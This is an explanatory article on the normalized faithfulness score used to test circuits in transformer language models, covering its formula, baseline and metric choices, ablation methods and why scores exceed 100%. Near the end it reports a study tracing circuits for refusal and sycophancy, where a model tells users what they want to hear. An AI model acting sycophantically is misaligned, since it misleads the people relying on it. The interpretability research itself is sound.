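# Normalized faithfulness scores for circuits and how their arithmetic goes wrong

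## What does a normalized faithfulness score measure?

A normalized faithfulness score measures how closely one part of a neural network, with the rest disabled, matches the whole network on a particular task. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Researchers in this field often claim that a small set of a model's components, called a *circuit*, carries out a task, and they commonly use the score to check such claims. The score is 0 if the circuit does no better than a model stripped of the relevant information, and 1 if it does exactly as well as the full model. It is a quotient of two differences and doesn't always behave as a percentage should, though reading the values between 0 and 1 as percentages, as most people do, is often harmless.

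### Circuits and the test of a circuit

These networks are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, small feed-forward networks) transform the information at a single position. Both kinds of component read from the stream and add their output back to it, so a component can influence any later component, even one several layers later (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*).

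This gives a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLPs, with an edge from each node to every later node that can receive its output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve heads, is tiny by present standards, but Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in it in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. A circuit is a subset of the nodes or edges, together with the claim that this subset carries out some task.

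The most studied task is *indirect object identification*, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 small sentences of this kind to continue:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The next word should be "Mary". A simple way to find it is to list the names so far, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced something close to this procedure to 26 attention heads. Some of the heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output. These heads make up 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position, if each head is counted only at the positions where it matters.

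The sentence above is a *clean prompt*, one that calls for the behaviour. A *corrupted prompt* is a matched sentence in which the decisive information is different. Hanna and colleagues make one by replacing the second "John" with a third name:

> When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to

No name occurs twice now, so the prompt gives little basis for predicting Mary over John. The grammar and the store are unchanged, and the next word should still be a name.

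A *metric*, written m, measures the behaviour as a number. A language model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The usual metric is the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Because of the exponential, a logit difference of d means that "Mary" has e^d times the probability of "John". At 0 the two names are equally likely, at 3 "Mary" is about twenty times as likely as "John", and below 0 "John" is more likely. For some tasks, researchers use a difference in probabilities instead.

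To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it by *ablation*, which replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the clean prompt. The simplest value is zero, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant. They instead used each component's average output over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. A third option is the component's output on a corrupted prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) stress in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the last two options remove what varies across the sentences and keep what is constant. These two methods therefore test how the model chooses between the names, but leave intact whatever makes it predict a name in the first place.

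The version of the test in Hanna and colleagues' paper works edge by edge:

1. Run the model on the Sally sentence and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on the John sentence. The input to each component is a sum of earlier outputs. For an edge inside the circuit, use the output from the present run; for an edge outside it, use the stored output from the Sally run.
3. Read the logit difference at the end, and average it over many such pairs of sentences.

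This procedure is equivalent to running the full model on the clean prompts if the circuit contains every edge, and on the corrupted prompts if it contains none. The score uses these two runs as its reference points.

All this concerns whether the circuit is *sufficient* for the task. Li and Subramani investigate the separate question of whether it is *necessary* by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running.

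### The formula

Write m(C) for the metric of the circuit, m(M) for that of the full model and m(∅) for the *baseline*, the metric when everything is ablated or the model runs on the corrupted prompt. The normalized faithfulness score is

S = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

The denominator is the *gap*, Δ, which must be nonzero. Suppose the average logit difference is 4 for the full model, 0 for the baseline and 3 for the circuit. Then S = (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.75, and a paper would report that the circuit recovers 75% of the model's performance.

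A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the baseline. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) sets every ablated component to its average value and describes the baseline as the model's "prior" performance, which is what the model can do with information about the task in general but none about the specific input. A score of 1 means that the circuit and the model have the same value on the metric, though they may arrive at it in different ways.

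There is a second way to write S, and most of what can go wrong with the score is easier to see in it. Let the *raw error* be m(C) − m(M), the circuit's departure from the model before any division. Then m(C) equals m(M) plus the raw error, and the numerator of S becomes m(M) − m(∅) plus the raw error, which is the gap plus the raw error. Dividing by the gap gives

S = 1 + raw error / Δ.

In the example the raw error is −1 and the gap is 4, so S = 1 − 1/4, or 75% again. The score combines the raw error, which depends on the circuit, with the gap, which depends only on the model, the prompts, the metric and the ablation method. A circuit that falls one logit short of the model therefore scores 75% when the gap is 4 and 90% when the gap is 10.

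Solving for the circuit's metric gives m(C) = m(∅) + S·Δ, so the score S is the circuit's position on a linear scale with the baseline at 0 and the full model at 1. A score can fall outside this range without any arithmetic error, just as an oven can be at 180 degrees on the Celsius scale, which puts 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point. For example, if the baseline has a logit difference of 0 and the full model has one of 4, a circuit with a logit difference of 5 scores 125% and one with a logit difference of −1 scores −25%.

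Marks and colleagues explain the score intuitively as the proportion of the model's performance that the circuit explains. That is fair as long as m(C) falls between the two reference points. But m(C) is a separate measurement on an altered network, not a part of m(M), so it can fall outside that range. The score is then negative or above 100%, which a true proportion cannot be.

### What the score ignores

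The position on the line, S, doesn't depend on the units of the metric. Replacing m with a·m + b, for any constants a ≠ 0 and b, leaves S unchanged because b drops out of both differences and a cancels in the quotient. Adding 10 to every reading in the example puts the model at 14, the baseline at 10 and the circuit at 13, which still gives 3/4. The plain ratio m(C)/m(M), which has no baseline, would rise from 75% to 93%.

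Reversing the sign of the metric does not change the score. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, defines the logit difference the other way round, subtracting the logit of the original prompt's correct answer. This reverses the sign of every reading but leaves the scores the same.

S stays the same only when the metric is shifted or stretched. The relation between logit difference and probability is nonlinear, so switching from one to the other changes S. For a single prompt with the example's numbers, and counting only the two names, logit differences of 4, 3 and 0 correspond to probabilities for "Mary" of about 0.98, 0.95 and 0.50. The circuit therefore scores 94% on probability and 75% on logit difference, even though its activations are the same.

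### Why researchers divide

Within one experiment, where the model, prompts, metric and ablation are fixed, ranking circuits by S gives the same order as ranking them by m(C) if the gap is positive. Anyone comparing two circuits could therefore use raw logit differences instead.

The division matters once scores are compared across experiments. Hanna and colleagues compared methods for finding circuits on six tasks. For IOI they used the logit difference, which has no upper limit. For a task in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, they used a difference in probabilities, which can't exceed 1. A shortfall of 0.5 would be minor on the first task and severe on the second. They introduced their normalized score for this reason, and it let them set the same target for all six tasks, a circuit with 1–2% of the edges that recovers at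 least 85% of the model's performance.

Mueller and colleagues had a similar need because their benchmark covers several tasks and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. They chose the ratio over the plain difference between circuit and model because it gives 0 and 1 fixed meanings.

Comparing a score of 75% on one task with 75% on another assumes that the gap between the baseline and the full model is equivalent in both. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it counts a gap of 4 logits and a gap of 0.4 logits both as 100%.

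### From 87% to a standard measure

The normalized score descends from the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their IOI circuit. They measured faithfulness as the absolute difference between the average logit differences of the model and the circuit. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The circuit's average differed from the model's by 0.46, which is 13% of 3.56, and the 87% is the remainder. The circuit's average was therefore about 3.10. The gap looks larger in terms of odds, since a logit difference of 3.56 favours the right name by about 35 to 1 and one of 3.10 by about 22 to 1.

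The 87% is calculated without a baseline, so it agrees with S only if the ablated model averages exactly zero. That may be nearly true for IOI, because the model favours Mary and John about equally when the prompt has no repeated name. It is far from true on tasks where the corrupted prompt reverses the answer. In subject–verb agreement, for example, the clean prompt may begin "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted one "The key on the cabinet", and the model then favours the wrong verb as strongly as it had favoured the right one. If the model scores 4 and the baseline is −4, a circuit that scores 0 is halfway between them, so S is 50% even though the plain ratio is 0%.

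The version with the baseline subtracted appeared in two papers in March 2024. Marks and colleagues used it to score circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small research model. Most nodes in their circuits were *features*, which are directions in the model's activations that a person can interpret. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of single neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Marks and colleagues also applied the formula to everything outside the circuit, where the ideal score is 0. Hanna and colleagues arrived at the same formula, with the model's performance on corrupted prompts as the baseline.

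Others soon adopted the score. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, used it on IOI, comparing years and completing Python documentation. Mueller and colleagues (2025) built their benchmark on it. They compute the score at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarize the resulting curve by the area under it and the area between the curve and the line S = 1. A community competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), then used those two areas to evaluate circuits.

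Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, call this quotient the Normalized Faithfulness Score and describe it as widely adopted, but note that its definition sets no bounds. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports 817 values of the score, 125 of them outside the range from 0 to 1.

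## Do papers that report this score compute the same quantity?

Papers that report "faithfulness" percentages often compute different quantities. They use several formulas, with different baselines, metrics and ablation methods, and Mueller and colleagues remark that the measure is "often defined ad hoc". Some of these differences are purely arithmetic, so a reader who knows the inputs can convert one score into another. This doesn't work when the ablation methods differ, because changing the method changes the network being tested.

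### The published formulas

The 87% in the original IOI paper fits two formulas. The circuit's logit difference was 3.10 and the model's was 3.56, a gap of 0.46, so 87% is both 3.10/3.56 and 1 − 0.46/3.56. Miller and colleagues use the first formula, dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which follows circuits as models are fine-tuned on arithmetic, uses the second. It computes 1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M), where F(M) is the model's performance and F(C) is the circuit's. The two formulas agree as long as the circuit doesn't score higher than the model. If the IOI circuit had scored 0.46 above the model, the first would have given 113% and the second would still have given 87%.

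The definition of F is also unclear. Wang, Hu and colleagues say their metric is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. But a model's divergence from its own output is zero, which would make the denominator zero. F must therefore be something else, and they describe it only as performance.

Two other papers differ on whether to subtract a baseline. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studies how four small language models detect mistakes in worked sums. It measures the logit difference between the answers "invalid" and "valid", and divides the circuit's value by the model's without subtracting a baseline. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compares the circuits that models use for the same task in text and in images. It subtracts the logit difference that remains when every component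 is ablated.

| Source | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The original IOI paper, as Miller and colleagues write its score | m(C) / m(M) | none |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | m(C) / m(M) | none |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | 1 − ∣m(M) − m(C)∣ / m(M) | none |
| Marks and colleagues | (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)) | every node at its average value |
| Mueller and colleagues; Nikankin and colleagues | (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)) | every component ablated |
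| Hanna and colleagues; the existing score as Wu and Barez define it | (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)) | the full model on corrupted prompts |

Wu and Barez give the last formula as the established score, but find it unreliable for single prompts and rely mainly on their own bounded measure, which also penalizes overshoot. The papers also differ in whether they divide for each prompt or only once.

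Ablating everything is equivalent to running the corrupted prompt if the ablation values come from that prompt, but not if they are averages. For example, both Marks and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues tested subject–verb agreement. If half the sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, an average activation doesn't indicate the subject's number, so the baseline of Marks and colleagues should lie near zero. The corrupted prompts of Hanna and colleagues reverse the answer, so their baseline lies well below zero.

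Papers that use the same formula can still mean different things by C. Marks and colleagues measure their circuits only from layer 2 onward, arguing that early components respond to specific words and may not carry over to new sentences. They leave everything before that layer intact, whether or not it is in the circuit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) follows their formula, but for the Pythia model it leaves only the embedding and the layer-0 features intact, so the circuit has to account for more of the network's computation.

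Other papers use the name "faithfulness" for different formulas. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines it as a distance between the circuit's and the model's scores, so a value near 0 is excellent. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) defines it as 1 minus a normalized divergence between the circuit's and the model's output distributions, so a value near 0 is very poor. A reported score should therefore come with at least a statement of whether higher or lower is better.

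### The effect of the baseline

The circuit from the earlier example, with m(C) = 3 and m(M) = 4, scores 87.5% if the baseline b is −4, 75% if b is 0, and 50% if b is 2. The circuit is one logit short of the model in all three cases.

The derivative gives the rate at which the score moves with the baseline:

dS/db = (m(C) − m(M)) / (m(M) − b)².

The rate at which the score changes with the baseline is the raw error divided by the square of the gap between the model and the baseline. As the baseline rises, the score falls for a circuit that undershoots the model and rises for one that overshoots it. The score becomes more sensitive as the baseline approaches the model's value. The example circuit loses about 1.6 percentage points per logit at b = −4, about 6 at b = 0 and 25 at b = 2.

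A circuit with zero raw error scores 100% with any baseline. The missing baseline matters little for the first circuits that Bertolazzi and colleagues found, because they kept adding edges until the score was between 99% and 101%. It matters more for the smaller circuits they derived from these. In Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, the 20 edges common to two error-detection circuits scored about 47%. The corrupted prompts in that study contain no mistake and lead the model to answer "valid", so a baseline taken from them would be negative. If that baseline were exactly the negative of the model's logit difference, the same circuit readings would score between 73% and 74%.

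That conversion follows from setting b = −m(M), which turns the formula into

S = ½ · (1 + m(C) / m(M)).

This is why a circuit with no preference between the two verbs scored 50% in the earlier agreement example. That score is arguably fair. The ablated components carry information from a prompt with the opposite answer, so they push towards the wrong verb or verdict, and a circuit that holds the output at neutral has counteracted half of that push. But someone who reads "recovers 50% of performance" will probably not picture a circuit that can't choose between "is" and "are". The score correctly describes where the circuit's output falls between two runs, but it is a misleading measure of how much of the task the circuit can do.

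Wang, Hu and colleagues cite the 85% that Hanna and colleagues reached with 1–2% of a model's edges. Because their own tasks are harder and their model is larger, they allow 5% of the edges and treat scores above 70% as reliable. Whether 70% is a lower threshold than 85% depends on the task, because the two scores use different scales. On a task where the corrupted prompt exactly reverses the answer, 85% on the scale of Hanna and colleagues is a plain ratio of 70%. On IOI, where the corrupted prompt leaves the two names about equally likely, it is a plain ratio of about 85%.

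Baselines can also be well above zero. In a multiple-choice marketing question given by Wu and Barez, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct assigns the correct option a probability 0.96 higher than the average for the wrong options. When they remove the question and leave the options, the gap is still 0.53, which they attribute to a bias towards certain positions in the list. A circuit that reproduced only this bias would score 0% if the baseline were subtracted and 55% if it were not. Subtracting the baseline clearly helps here, because the bias has nothing to do with answering the question.

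All these conversions hold m(C) fixed. But the corrupted prompt often supplies both the baseline and the values of the ablated components, so using a different corrupted prompt also changes m(C). A reader can therefore use the conversions to rescore the same measurements under another formula, but not to work out how the circuit would have behaved under another corruption.

### The effect of the metric

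As the first section showed, the example circuit scores 75% on logit difference and about 94% on probability difference. If only two answers are possible and their logits differ by d, their probabilities differ by tanh(d/2), which rises steeply near d = 0 and flattens as it approaches 1. The model's logit difference of 4 gives a probability difference of 0.964, and the circuit's 3 gives 0.905. The missing logit lowers the probability score only a little because the curve is fairly flat between d = 3 and d = 4.

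Metric and baseline interact, as the same circuit shows when scored six ways:

| Baseline, in logits | Score on logit difference | Score on probability difference |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 87.5% | 97% |
| 0 | 75% | 94% |
| 2 | 50% | 71% |

Using probabilities instead of logits can also lower a circuit's score. If the baseline is at −4 and the full model is at 4, a circuit at −2 scores a quarter in logits but only about a tenth in probabilities, because probability rises slowly between −4 and −2.

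The two metrics differ in a second way because a real model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary. The probability difference between two names is then tanh(d/2) multiplied by their total probability, so it also depends on how likely the model is to output either name. Suppose a circuit matches the model's logit difference exactly but gives the two names only half as much total probability as the model does, with the rest going to words like "the". With a baseline of zero, the circuit scores 100% on logit difference and 50% on probability difference.

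The choice between probability differences and logit differences sometimes depends on the task. In the year-completion task, any later year is correct, so Hanna and colleagues can add up the probabilities of all the valid endings and subtract those of the invalid ones. A logit difference needs one right answer and one wrong one, or some rule for combining several. But researchers also use different metrics for the same task. For subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues use probabilities, while Marks and colleagues describe their metric as a difference in log probabilities, which equals the logit difference because the normalizing total cancels. Their table of example sentences, however, writes plain probabilities. Wu and Barez use probability differences in their worked examples and logit differences in their main experiments. If a score from either paper is quoted without its metric,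 it is hard to tell which difference was used.

### The effect of the ablation

The best-known evidence that the ablation method matters dates from 2024, when Miller and colleagues rescored existing circuits under different test procedures. They list six decisions that an experimenter has to make:

- how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads and MLPs or into single neurons;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output;
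- which values to put in place of the originals;
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some;
- whether to destroy information in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted run;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

In a table of seven earlier studies, no two made all six decisions the same way. Some of the differences seem minor but change the test. For example, restoring a circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run lets the clean signal leave the circuit through edges outside it, whereas corrupting everything outside the circuit in a clean run confines the signal to the circuit's own edges.

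In their main case study, they kept one circuit fixed, the 26-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, and varied how they evaluated it. They scored it with the plain ratio m(C)/m(M). This ratio has no baseline, and the full model's logit difference, m(M), does not depend on the ablation, so changing the ablation affected the score only through m(C).

Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating nodes. Replacing a node's output affects every later component, while replacing an edge affects only one. The original IOI paper described its circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating nodes. The procedure closest to the paper's claim, which ablates edges and distinguishes between token positions, gave a median score well over 100%.

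Ablating at every token position, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies, consistently lowered the score. Values resampled from a single three-name sentence gave lower scores than averages over 100 such sentences, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes, not for edges. The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences averaged, which is consistent with the lower scores from resampling, since resampling is much like averaging over one sentence. The original paper used about seven sentences per template.

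Hanna and colleagues had guessed a few months earlier that averages and corrupted activations would give similar results. The test contradicts this guess for nodes but not for edges, which are what they ablate.

Miller and colleagues also found that sentences naming the repeated person first scored higher than those naming the other person first. They found that scores varied widely between individual prompts, which an average hides.

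Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. They show this most clearly with a tiny transformer whose weights are compiled from a known program rather than trained. The program computes, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge in this network carries two kinds of information, but the program uses only one of them, the position of each token. Positions are the same in all inputs of the same length, so resampling preserves them and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the circuit does need the edge. An earlier study had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, and none of the three circuit-finding algorithms it tested fully recovered that circuit. All three relied on resampling or an approximation to it. When Miller and colleagues scored edge-based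 versions of the algorithms against the circuit that resampling requires, all three recovered it perfectly.

On this view, two ablation methods can give the same circuit different scores without contradicting each other. Zero ablation also tests whether the circuit can predict that a name comes next, which mean ablation leaves to the rest of the network. This argument supports choosing between zeros and averages well, but it is weak support for choosing between an average over seven sentences and one over a hundred, since hardly anyone has a hypothesis about the model that requires averaging over seven. Differences in score caused by the number of sentences are better treated as measurement error.

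### Rankings, and attempts at a standard

The choice of ablation can change how circuits rank against each other, as well as their scores. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, built many circuits of equal size by swapping components in and out of known circuits, and scored them by how closely their output distributions matched the model's. They then checked on unseen prompts how often each circuit gave the model's answer or, for year completion, a valid year. This check always used resampled values. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better score did worse on the check.

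For year completion, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs when it used resampling and 53.4%, about chance, when it used zeros. The check also uses resampling, which gives resampling an advantage, so the comparison is better evidence that the two methods disagree than that zeros are wrong. Zeros did not always do worst. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions of it, averages misranked 33.9% of the pairs and zeros 3.9%. These scores were divergences, not the normalized score, but normalization would not have corrected the rankings, since dividing by a positive gap leaves the order unchanged.

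The main response has been to fix the choices in advance. Mueller and colleagues, citing Miller and colleagues, assign each prompt in their benchmark a permanent corrupted partner. They note that replacing a name in an IOI sentence with a random one changes the task from producing the right name to choosing it over a random name. They also fix the metric m as the logit difference, while conceding that "no choice of m is perfect". The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task kept these definitions, along with a rule that converts the size of a node or neuron circuit into an equivalent number of edges, so that sizes are comparable too.

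A shared definition lets researchers reuse old results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares a new method with older ones on Llama 3.1 and takes the older methods' scores directly from the benchmark paper. Sharing only the formula would not be enough to justify this reuse. For example, Nikankin and colleagues cite the benchmark for their normalization, but they pair each prompt with a randomly chosen one that has a different answer.

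Some researchers also reject the benchmark's choices. For multiple-choice questions, one of its corruptions relabels the options from A, B, C and D to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Wu and Barez object that the resulting circuits mostly match labels and have little to do with knowing the answer. They keep the options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so that their circuits capture how the model relates the question to the options. Both studies use science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge and divide by the gap between a clean run and a corrupted one, but a score of 80% would describe a different ability in each.

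## Why can a circuit score above 100%?

A circuit can score above 100% even if researchers agree on the formula, metric, baseline and ablation. This usually happens because the circuit leaves out components of the model that work against the right answer. The score can also exceed 100% because the gap in the denominator is tiny or negative.

### Contributions that cancel

The simplest way to see this is an additive model, in which each component adds a fixed amount to the logit difference whatever the other components do. Suppose the baseline is 0, one group of components contributes +5 and another contributes −2. The full model's logit difference is then 3, and so is the gap. A circuit that keeps only the +5 scores

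S = 5/3 ≈ 167%.

A circuit that keeps +3 of the +5 and none of the −2 has a logit difference of 3, so it scores exactly 100%. It lacks two-fifths of what supports the answer and everything that opposes it, and the two omissions cancel. Readers can tell from a score of 167% that something is missing, but not from a score of 100% reached in this way.

To generalize, let P be the total of the supporting contributions and N the size of the opposing ones, so that the gap is P − N. If the circuit omits P_out of the support and N_out of the opposition, then

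S = 1 + (N_out − P_out) / (P − N).

The numerator of the fraction is the raw error. The score exceeds 100% whenever the circuit omits more opposition than support, and it can go no higher than P/(P − N), which it reaches by keeping all the support and none of the opposition. With P fixed at 5, the results are:

| Opposition (N) | Gap | Score with all the support and no opposition | Share of the support that gives 100% with no opposition |
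|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 125% | 80% |
| 2 | 3 | 167% | 60% |
| 4 | 1 | 500% | 20% |

The supporting components are identical in every row. Only components outside the circuit raise the score from 100% to 500%, so a very high score may reflect how strongly those components push against the model's answer more than how well the researchers chose the circuit. In the last row, a circuit can miss four-fifths of the support and still match the model exactly.

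### Heads that lower the right answer

The original IOI paper found two attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name. It called them *negative name mover heads*, in contrast to the *name mover heads* that copy the correct name to the output. Its circuit includes both kinds.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what these two heads do on ordinary text, concentrating on one of them, head 7 in layer 10. They call its main role copy suppression, and describe it in three steps:

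1. Earlier components predict that a word already in the text will come next.
2. The head attends back to the previous occurrence of that word.
3. It lowers the word's logit.

For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again, and suppressing "love" makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of completions where the head most improved GPT-2's predictions, and found that 80% were cases of copy suppression. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained.

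The head therefore helps on text in general, where naive copying is often a mistake. But in an IOI sentence, the right answer is a name that has already appeared. The name movers raise the logit for "Mary", and the negative heads then lower it. A circuit without the negative heads would do better at IOI than GPT-2 does, but it would leave out part of how GPT-2 handles the sentence.

### A score of 348%

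A much larger overshoot appeared in the 2024 paper *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, which studies *garden path* sentences. These suggest one reading and turn out to have another. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the bill is what the politician signed, or with "was", if the bill begins a new clause. "The guitarist knew the song" can likewise continue with a full stop or with "was". Both continuations are valid, so one would expect some features to favour the first and others the second.

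In Pythia-70M, the 65-feature circuit for the "politician" type scored 348%, while the 155-feature circuit for the "guitarist" type scored 20%. The same procedure on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, gave 23% for "politician" and 7% for "guitarist", so the "politician" sentences don't always produce a score above 100%.

The paper attributes the 3.48 to missing features, probably many of those that favour the comma. The selection rule admitted any feature with a large enough estimated effect in either direction, so it did not exclude these features by sign. When the researchers lowered the threshold to admit more features, the score approached 1 slowly and unsteadily. The additive model predicts this kind of path, because each new supporting feature raises the score and each opposing one lowers it. However, the approach to 1 is weak evidence for the explanation, because a circuit that includes everything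 must score 1 whatever caused the earlier overshoot.

The explanation also requires an assumption about the baseline. Omitting features that favour the comma moves the circuit towards "was", but this counts as overshoot only if the full model is closer to "was" than the baseline is. The full model assigns the comma a higher probability than "was" in these sentences, so the ablated model used as the baseline would have to favour the comma by an even larger margin. That is plausible, since commas are common.

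The score divides by a gap in logits for each sentence and then averages the quotients. The size of those gaps would help to settle the matter, but the paper plots the model's preference as an average difference in probabilities. With only 24 sentences of each type, one extreme quotient could account for the whole result. If 23 sentences scored exactly 1 and the last scored about 60, the average would be 3.48. Missing features, a few sentences with tiny gaps, or both could therefore have produced the number.

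The paper also describes a score of 3.48 as a logit difference more than 300% higher than the model's. Under the formula, this score means that the circuit is 3.48 times as far from the baseline as the model is, or 248% further. The score equals the ratio of the two logit differences only if the baseline is zero.

The circuit still contains features that matter to the behaviour, even though it reproduces the behaviour badly. When the researchers switched on or off the features that detect subjects and objects, along with a group that marks clause structure, Pythia's preferred continuation reversed. Doing the same to equal numbers of random features changed nothing.

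### When contributions do not add up

The additive model assumes that a component contributes the same amount whether or not the others are running. The negative heads violate this assumption, since McDougall and colleagues found that their effect on IOI depends entirely on the name movers. Suppose the negative heads remove 40% of whatever the name movers write. The full model's logit difference is still 5 − 2 = 3. Ablating the negative heads raises it to 5, so their measured effect is −2, as before. But ablating the name movers lowers it only to 0, because the negative heads then have nothing to remove, so the name movers' measured effect is 3 instead of 5. The two effects now sum to 1, although the gap is 3.

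The circuits that score 167% and 100% in the additive example keep those scores under this rule, because neither contains the negative heads. A circuit that keeps +3 of the support together with the negative heads gets a different score. It rises from 33%, (3 − 2)/3, to 60%, (3 − 1.2)/3, because the heads now remove 1.2 instead of 2.

This is a case of *self-repair*, in which later components compensate for the ablation of earlier ones. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely next word, so two heads in GPT-2 are not the only components that oppose the leading answer. Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been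 an obvious explanation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads, using a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training text. For each head, it averaged over the 2% of tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect, to separate repair from noise. The model compensated imperfectly for many heads in the later layers. The same pattern held across model sizes and families.

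To split the compensation on IOI into parts, McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main name movers and measured how much each later head contributed to the logit difference before and after. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change, because they stopped suppressing the right name. Other heads, known as *backup heads*, began to promote it.

Self-repair affects the score only through components that are still running, and ablating everything outside the circuit disables the backups there. But a circuit that contains backup heads and lacks some name movers can score higher than the heads' usual contributions would suggest. A circuit can also score above 100% when it includes a negative head. If it lacks the edge from the name movers to that head, the head receives their output from the corrupted run and has less to suppress. A similar effect may explain the median well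 over 100% that Miller and colleagues measured for the edge-based IOI circuit. That circuit includes both negative heads, so leaving them out cannot be the cause.

### A check on additivity

One can test whether a circuit's contribution adds to that of the rest of the model by comparing the circuit's score when everything else is ablated with the percentage of the gap lost when only the circuit is ablated. In an additive model, the two percentages are equal, because removing the circuit removes exactly what it contributes by itself.

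Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, report both numbers for circuits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They study refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each trait, they start from a direction in the model's activations that changes the behaviour when researchers steer along it. They then look for a circuit that restores the activation along that direction after an intervention alters it. In these experiments, the metric m is the size of that activation. For sycophancy, they also look for circuits that run from the user's instructions to the model's preference between stored sycophantic and normal answers.

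| Circuit | Edges | Score | Gap lost when the circuit is ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 699 | 98.8% | 93.9% |
| Sycophancy direction, top-ranked edges | 3,000 | 103.0% | 87.3% |
| Sycophancy direction, connected paths only | 16,451 | 101.3% | 87.4% |
| Sycophancy, instructions to answer | 9,776 | 16.9% | 101.1% |
| Sycophancy, instructions to answer | 99,979 | 76.8% | 100.2% |

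The 3,000-edge set recovers 103.0% alone, and the rest of the model still retains 12.7% without it. These add up to 115.7%, so the two parts partly duplicate each other, as a head and its backup would. By contrast, the 9,776-edge circuit recovers only 16.9% alone, and the rest of the model recovers nothing without it, so most of the effect appears only when both are running. Adding up a fixed contribution from each edge could not produce these numbers.

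The set of edges that scored 103.0% also does not form complete paths from the input, and some of its edges are next to the target. A circuit limited to complete paths needed more than five times as many edges to score 101.3%. A circuit can therefore score above 100% without any path from the prompt to the quantity it is supposed to produce.

### Is overshoot a success or an error?

Whether a score above 100% is better than 100% depends on what the circuit is for. If researchers want to find the components that produce a behaviour, 130% is better because the circuit produces the behaviour more strongly. If they want to reproduce the model, 130% is as wrong as 70%, since the raw error is three-tenths of the gap in both cases. The circuit that scores 130% is probably missing components that oppose the behaviour, though, while the one that scores 70% is probably missing some that support it.

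Mueller and colleagues argue that both aims are legitimate, but that researchers have used the word "faithfulness" for both, and that some studies search for circuits with one aim and score them by the other. They count the original IOI paper and the work of Hanna and colleagues among the studies that look for any component with a measurable effect, positive or negative. Yet the 85% target of Hanna and colleagues sets only a minimum, so a circuit that scores 130% passes while one that scores 84% fails.

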